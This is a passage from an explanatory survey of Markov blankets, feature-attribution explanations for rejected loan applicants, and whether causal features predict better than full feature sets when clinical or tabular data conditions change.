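Their own experiment shows that the assumption fails for ordinary models. DIME, EDDI and GSMRL found more ways to flip predictions than EDFA did, and Galwaduge and Samarabandu attribute this to features outside the blanket, which could have helped only if the models responded to them.

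We should expect this from models trained on all columns. Chen and colleagues note that elastic net, a popular kind of regression, spreads weight across correlated features. Suppose a lender's model gives two points for a missed payment, two for the late fee that follows it, and none for a change of bank. It rejects anyone with three or more points. The fee is outside the blanket of financial difficulty because it adds no information about it once the lender knows about the missed payment. An applicant with both has four points and is rejected.

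| Feature | Would changing it alone flip the decision? | EDFA's group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | yes | counterfactual |
| Change of bank | no | semifactual |
| Late fee | yes | alterfactual |

EDFA would label the late fee irrelevant for this applicant, although a refund would reduce the score to two and reverse the decision. It would also keep the change of bank in the semifactual group, as if further information might make it matter, even though this model never uses it.

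The opposite error is less likely because EDFA runs the model before it labels a feature counterfactual. That label therefore doesn't depend on the aligned-model assumption, which matters when EDFA rules out features without testing them.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu argue that ignoring features outside the blanket makes the model harder to game, though they did not measure how easily people could manipulate the models. Their argument is reasonable for the fee in this example, since refunding it would hardly improve the applicant's finances. But the missed payment is in the blanket, and erasing it from the record wouldn't improve the applicant's finances either, because it is an effect of financial difficulty.

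A lender could make the assumption true by training its model only on the features in the blanket. Otherwise, it is safer to use the blanket of the model's output, which by definition includes every feature the model responds to.

EDFA's other guarantee, which concerns advice given before all the facts are in, doesn't require an aligned model. EDFA checks on a separate group of people how often later information overturns early advice, and stops asking questions once the model is certain enough. Galwaduge and Samarabandu set the threshold so that, with 95% confidence, at most 20% of people get advice that doesn't last. A conservative formula for the number of people needed for this check is

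n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2 · (α − R)²),

where α is the permitted failure rate, R the lowest observed one, and δ the chance that the guarantee is wrong. With α = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the check needs 150 people if R is 0.10 and 600 if it is 0.15. The guarantee is an average over everyone, so it doesn't give the risk for a particular applicant. And since EDFA never asks for features outside the blanket, it seems to cover only later information about blanket members.

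### What a top-N list tells a rejected applicant

A large attribution doesn't mean that changing the feature would help. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one input, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. But 2 is also the highest possible output, so any change to x would lower it.

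Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, show that the top feature may be the only one that can't affect a decision. Their example fits a lender that looks at three risk factors, each either present (1) or absent (0), and rejects anyone with a score of at least 1:

score = A + B + 10AC + 10BC.

An applicant with all three features has a score of 22. Compared with an applicant who has none, the Shapley values are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. Without C, the score would be 2 and the lender would still reject the applicant. The lender rejects everyone with A or B, whatever the value of C, so the Markov blanket of the decision is A and B. It correctly omits C, even though C has the largest attribution.

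But the blanket doesn't show that this applicant would have to remove both A and B. If the lender rejected only people who had both, removing either one would be enough, but the blanket would be the same. Shapley values for the decision, rather than the score, are also 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in both cases.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues recommend listing the smallest sets of changes that would reverse the decision. For one simulated rejection of a $28,000 loan, they found six such sets. Reducing the loan to the average amount would be enough on its own, and the other five all involved a higher income. SHAP ranked the loan amount first, but its scores didn't show that this one change would be enough.

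Cheon and colleagues measured how often top-four lists include a feature that would flip the decision on its own. The table shows their results for logistic regression.

| Data | Rejected applicants whom a single change could help | SHAP list includes such a change | LIME list includes such a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| GMSC | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

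On HELOC, 77.3% of the SHAP lists contained no feature that could change the decision by itself, but for 59% of the applicants no such feature existed. Among the other applicants, SHAP listed at least one for 55% and LIME for 18%. On German Credit, much of the problem was that people can change only nine of the 36 columns. When Cheon and colleagues left out the other columns, SHAP's figure rose from zero to 34.9%. A Markov blanket has the same weakness, because it may also contain features that people can't change, such as age.

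The order of the features can also mislead. Mothilal and Tan studied a model with 222 features that predicts whether emergency patients will be admitted to hospital. Changing only LIME's third-ranked feature flipped the prediction almost twice as often as changing only the first or the second. In about 26% of cases, that third feature was the triage nurse's rating of how urgent the case was.

Applicants also need to know whether to raise or lower a feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for fairly rich classes of model, such as neural networks, SHAP values can't guarantee a better answer to this question than random guessing. Because SHAP compares the applicant with other people, two models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant can still produce the same score if they differ by the right amount elsewhere. The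 theorem doesn't cover linear models or LIME. In experiments on real data, including credit approvals, SHAP was usually close to random guessing, while LIME sometimes did much better.

The direction of change that leads to approval can be surprising. In the GMSC data, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 whose only way to get approval by changing their income was to lower it by at least 581. Another applicant, who was using 99% of their available credit, needed to bring that figure below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. Neither a Markov blanket nor a top-N list contains such thresholds. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can always point towards a better outcome and vary smoothly between similar applicants. For instance, if a model approves both low and high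 values of a feature, the advice has to switch abruptly from "lower it" to "raise it" somewhere in between.

With logistic regression on HELOC, 22.2% of rejected applicants could not reverse the decision by any permitted change, and another 36.8% would have had to change at least two features together. SHAP and LIME still listed four reasons for each of these applicants. EDFA's counterfactual group would be empty for both kinds of applicant, because EDFA sorts features by changing one at a time. To tell the two groups apart, a lender has to test combinations of changes on the model.

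## Clinical data and changed conditions: when causes predict better than the full blanket

The Markov blanket of an outcome reflects the conditions under which the data were collected. If a new treatment or a move to another hospital changes those conditions, a model that uses the whole blanket can predict worse than one that uses only the outcome's causes.

### When someone sets an effect

Suppose P is a patient's exposure to a risk factor, Y is the severity of a disease, and C is a symptom:

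Y = P + noise
C = Y + other noise

The Markov blanket of the target Y consists of its parent P and its child C. P and both noise terms have variance 1. The best prediction of Y from both P and C is (P + C)/2, with an average squared error of 0.5. The best prediction from P alone is P itself, with an average squared error of 1.

Now suppose a drug sets the symptom to a level unrelated to the disease, which still has its old variance of 3. The old model's error is then

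Y − (P + C)/2 = P/2 + noise − C/2,

which has a variance of 1/4 + 1 + 3/4 = 2. The error from P alone is still 1, because the drug didn't change how P affects Y. The blanket was correct for the old data, but the drug removed the arrow from Y to C, so the blanket is now P alone.

The table shows how the two models, both fitted to the old data, cope with other changes.

| Change | Error from P and C | Error from P alone |
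|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 1 |
| P becomes four times as variable | 0.5 | 1 |
| the drug sets C in a third of patients | 1 | 1 |
| the drug sets C in all patients | 2 | 1 |
| an unrecorded cause raises Y by 2 | 1.5 | 5 |

The cause alone predicts Y better than the full blanket does if the drug affects more than a third of patients. It does much worse in the last row, because the symptom reflects part of the unexpected rise in Y and the risk factor doesn't.

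When a child stops being a reliable predictor, the spouse that helps to interpret it can become unreliable too. In the two-feature flu example, suppose every patient uses a nasal spray that stops all sneezing. The classifier now gives a flu probability of 5.3% for patients with hay fever and 2.4% for everyone else, although 10% of each group still has flu.

The redundant features that a blanket leaves out can be unreliable too. Yu and colleagues give the example of yellow fingers, which stop predicting lung cancer once smokers avoid the stains. If smoking is in the table, yellow fingers are redundant, and a model restricted to the blanket doesn't use them. But coughing is a child of lung cancer and belongs to the blanket, so the model's predictions could still be wrong when patients take cough medicine.

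The blanket also doesn't show which features someone could change to affect the outcome. Raising P by 1 raises Y by 1, but raising C by 1 raises the prediction by 0.5 without changing Y. This is why advice to a loan applicant can change a lender's decision without improving the applicant's finances. Changing a feature affects the outcome only if the feature is a cause, and some causes, such as living with a schoolchild in the flu example, are outside the blanket because they act through another feature.

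### Finding causes by comparing environments

If the relation between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when other things change, an analyst can look for causes by checking which relations are stable. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turns this idea into a method that needs data from at least two environments, such as two hospitals, or patients before and after a drug is introduced. For every set of features, the method tests whether the same regression, with the same spread of errors, fits all environments. It then returns the features that appear in every set that passes.

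The table applies the method to the risk factor and the symptom, with unlimited data. In the third environment, P has variance 4.

| Features used | Ordinary patients | Drug sets C | P more variable | Same in all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | variance of Y is 2 | variance of Y is 2 | variance of Y is 5 | no |
| P | P | P | P | yes |
| C | 0.67 · C | 0 | 0.83 · C | no |
| P and C | 0.5 · P + 0.5 · C | P | 0.5 · P + 0.5 · C | no |

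Only the set containing P passes, so the method correctly returns P. With only the first two environments, the empty set would also pass, because the drug doesn't change Y. The accepted sets would then have nothing in common, so the method would return no causes. With only the first and third, P would pass both alone and together with C, and the method would return P.

If S* is the set of direct causes, Ŝ the set the method returns, and α the significance level of the tests, then

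P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The guarantee holds because the tests wrongly reject the true set with probability at most α, and whenever they accept it, it contains every feature common to all accepted sets. The analyst doesn't need to assume faithfulness or know which variables changed between environments. But the changes must not act directly on the outcome, and the basic method also assumes that no unrecorded variable affects both the outcome and its causes.

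The guarantee covers only wrongly included features, so the method can still miss features that belong. In one example, Peters and colleagues looked for causes of getting a college degree among 13 attributes of 4,739 American pupils. They treated pupils who lived near a four-year college and those farther away as two environments. Of the 8,192 possible sets of attributes, 1,565 passed. Only two attributes had an effect clearly different from zero: the pupil's test score and whether the father had a degree.

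Peters and colleagues also tested the method on yeast, where they could check its answers against experiments. The data covered 6,170 genes in 160 ordinary samples and 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. Eight of the method's predictions that one gene affects another could be checked against a deletion experiment, and six were correct. Random guessing would be correct 9.2% of the time, and the top eight pairs from other methods included one or two correct ones. When Peters and colleagues accepted models that fitted less well, only 9 of 21 pairs were correct.

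### Effects that remain reliable

Dropping every effect of the outcome can discard useful information, since a change in conditions may not alter some of them. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the stable blanket, which contains the direct causes and any other variables in the Markov blanket that remain reliable.

To find the stable blanket in a known graph, one first removes every child of the outcome that the interventions act on directly, along with everything that child affects. The stable blanket is the smallest set of the remaining features that makes the other remaining ones redundant. If some clinics hand out the nasal spray, the stable blanket of flu in the six-feature example is contact and headache. Sneezing is removed because the spray acts on it directly, and hay fever drops out because it was informative only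 alongside sneezing.

Suppose the patients with disease Y also have a blood test D, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1, and the drug doesn't affect it.

| Features used | Error for ordinary patients | Error when the drug sets C |
|---|---|---|
| P (the cause) | 1 | 1 |
| P and D (the stable blanket) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P, C and D (the Markov blanket) | 0.33 | 1 |

The stable blanket predicts best for patients on the drug, with half the error of the causes alone. It is somewhat less accurate than the Markov blanket for ordinary patients.

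Training on a mixture of environments doesn't solve the problem by itself. Pfister and colleagues analyse a model like the one with P and C, in which the environment also shifts C by an amount with variance V. An ordinary regression on the pooled data gives C a weight of 1/(2 + V). The weight falls from 0.5 when V is 0 to 0.33 when V is 1, but it never reaches zero, so a large enough shift in a new environment can still make the predictions badly wrong.

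Their own method, stabilized regression, fits a model to every set of features and averages the predictions, giving most weight to models that predict well and vary little between environments. They applied it to 3,939 proteins from the livers of mice on low-fat and high-fat diets. The target was a protein involved in making cholesterol, and the method found many proteins already known to take part in that process. It also separated those whose relation to the target stayed the same under both diets from those whose relation changed.

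*Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) extends the theory to graphs with unrecorded variables and to variables that affect each other in a loop, such as price and supply. With unrecorded variables, there may be more than one candidate for the stable blanket. In one of the paper's graphs, two ways of cutting the connection between an intervention and the outcome lead to two candidate sets, one with five features and one with four. With loops alone, the smallest stable set is still unique. These results are useful only to someone who already knows the graph and where the interventions act.

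### Blankets for patients with spinal cord injuries

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) learns Markov blankets from two datasets from the Swiss Paraplegic Center. The first has 250 records, mostly of pressure injuries (bedsores) that patients developed in hospital. The second covers 266 stays by 174 patients who had surgery for such injuries. Both have many missing values, and they share only nine variables.

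The method first fills in missing values with typical ones and learns a causal graph of the nine shared variables from all 516 records. It uses FCI, a search algorithm that allows for unrecorded common causes, and forbids arrows from later measurements to earlier ones. It then learns a larger graph for each dataset, adds the arrows from the shared graph, and identifies the Markov blankets. Finally, it fills in the missing values again by predicting each variable from its blanket, and repeats the search until the blankets stop changing.

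In the shared graph, age, albumin and haemoglobin are causes of length of stay. The arrows point this way largely because of the rule about time, since a measurement at admission can't be an effect of how long the patient later stayed. In the larger graphs, the three links appear in at most 17% of resampled datasets. The method adds them back to the final blankets because a few hundred records may be too few to detect them. Adding them raised R² from 0.694 to 0.718 in the first dataset and lowered it from 0.743 to 0.735 in the second, so it's unclear whether they belong there.

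Models predicted about as well from the blankets as from the full tables. For length of stay, TabPFN reached an R² of 0.745 with the 21 blanket features in the first dataset and 0.761 with all 43 features. In the second, it reached 0.710 with 34 features and 0.779 with all 87. For complications after surgery, a model using a blanket of 50 features ranked a patient with the complication above one without it 77.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% using all features.

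These figures are less useful in clinical practice than they look. In the second dataset, the blanket for length of stay includes events during the stay, such as complications and the number of days on antibiotics. Using only information available at admission, TabPFN reached an R² of at most 0.34. Li and colleagues count all 34 features as causal ancestors (direct or indirect causes) because of when the hospital records them. But a longer stay also leaves more time for antibiotics, so some of these causal links may run in the opposite direction. Learned blankets were often incomplete even in simulated tables with 1,000 rows, and these datasets are much smaller.

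### Steering a model towards causes

Li and colleagues also tried to make TabPFN rely more on causes without retraining it. TabPFN gives every column an attention score that determines how much the prediction depends on it. Their steering method adds a constant, 2 in the clinical tests, to the scores of the chosen columns. Because TabPFN exponentiates the scores before normalizing them, adding 2 multiplies a chosen column's weight relative to the unchosen columns by e², or about 7.4.

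To see how steering changed the explanations, they computed marginal Shapley values, replacing missing features with their averages. They divided the total size of the values for ancestors of the outcome by the total for all other features. The table shows some of these ratios, converted into the ancestors' share of the total.

| Outcome and features | Attention steered | Ratio before | Ratio after | Ancestors' share |
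|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone infection, blanket of 6 | from the outcome to its ancestors | 2.73 | 4.24 | 73% → 81% |
| Bone infection, blanket of 6 | between features | 2.73 | 2.08 | 73% → 68% |
| Complication, 10 features chosen by a random forest | between features | 0.21 | 0.45 | 17% → 31% |

At the fixed steering strength of 2, accuracy for infections and complications changed no more than it would by chance. When Li and colleagues used the training data to set the strength, the result was usually almost no steering. A top-N explanation of the steered model could therefore list more causes even though the model predicts no better.

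The test patients came from the same hospital, where the non-causal relations still held, so this result doesn't show that steering is useless. In 144 simulated causal models with changed conditions, steering improved the ranking of cases by 1.1 percentage points on average. The gain was 2.9 points when the data used to choose the steering strength had changed in the same way as the test data. Steering with a random graph brought no gain.

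Li and colleagues derive a rule from these simulations. If only the mix of patients changes, while the relation between features and outcome stays the same, the model should focus on the full blanket. If the relations between the outcome and its non-causal features no longer hold, the model should focus on the causal ancestors. The hospital data fit the first case, since a program could partly distinguish training from test patients, but the relation between features and outcome seemed stable. Steering TabPFN towards the blanket raised R² for length of stay after surgery by 0.029 at the fixed strength. When the training data determined the strength, the gain was only 0.009 and not significant.

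The rule holds in the simple example with P and C when P becomes more variable and when the drug sets C in all patients. It doesn't cover the case where an unrecorded cause raises Y itself, and there using only P increases the error from 1.5 to 5. The rule is also limited to two options, and a stable blanket can do better than both if the analyst knows which relations will stop holding. A hospital that wants to use a model elsewhere therefore has to know in advance what will be different there.

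### Do causes transfer better in real tables?

In the Causation and Prediction Challenge of 2008, contestants trained models on unmanipulated data, then predicted outcomes in test sets where an outside agent had set some of the variables.

*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), the largest comparison on real tabular data, found no advantage in predicting from causes. It covered 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Nastl and Hardt used published research to sort the features by their causal relation to the outcome. For diabetes, they labelled four of 25 features as clearly causal, including education and former smoking, and six as effects, such as high blood pressure. They trained models on some groups of people and tested them on others.

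In all 16 tasks, models with all features were at least as accurate as models with only causal features, within the margin of error, on both the original and the new groups. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. In each of the five tasks with features that were clearly effects of the outcome, adding those features to the causes improved accuracy on the new groups. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of the six tasks where Nastl and Hardt ran it.

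Nastl and Hardt didn't test Markov blankets, but their result for effects suggests that dropping children from a blanket would often make predictions worse. This doesn't contradict the theory that causes are the safest choice if the table records all of them and the features can change in arbitrary ways. They argue that real tables rarely meet these conditions. Their causal groups were also sometimes tiny, with five of 7,491 features in two of the hospital tasks. A cause may also have a different effect in another place. For example, smaller classes seem to have helped pupils in Tennessee much more than in California.

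Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks in which causal features did worst. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between groups, while the relations of many others hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables interfered. This defends the theory but shows that it is hard to apply, because careful reading of the research wasn't enough to identify features with stable relations.

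They also present a simulation in which causes win:

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the cause, r stands for the other features, and s changes from 1 in training to −1 in testing. If there is one other feature and all coefficients and variances are 1, the error from x alone is 2 in both settings, while the error from both features rises from 1 to 5. But r appears in the equation that generates y, so it looks like a cause whose effect reverses. The simulation shows the value of stable relations, whether or not they are causal.

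*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the success of using all features to unrecorded causes that differ between environments. In the paper's example, Y increases with X within every environment, but an unrecorded variable U has a different average in each, so a regression on the pooled data shows Y decreasing with X. Adding a feature that carries information about U improves predictions in new environments, even if that feature has no effect on Y. The symptom C helped in the same way when an unrecorded cause raised the severity of the disease.

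*When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, gives accuracies in new environments for Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. The "arguably causal" group contains both clear and plausible causes. Group DRO, IRM and VREx are training methods designed for changing environments.

| Method | Clear causes | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
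| Multilayer perceptron | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

Using only the clear causes gave the worst results with every method, by up to seven percentage points. The two larger groups of features were within two points of each other, and three of the five methods did slightly better without the features that are unlikely to be causes. These results are therefore much stronger evidence against using only the clear causes than for using every feature.
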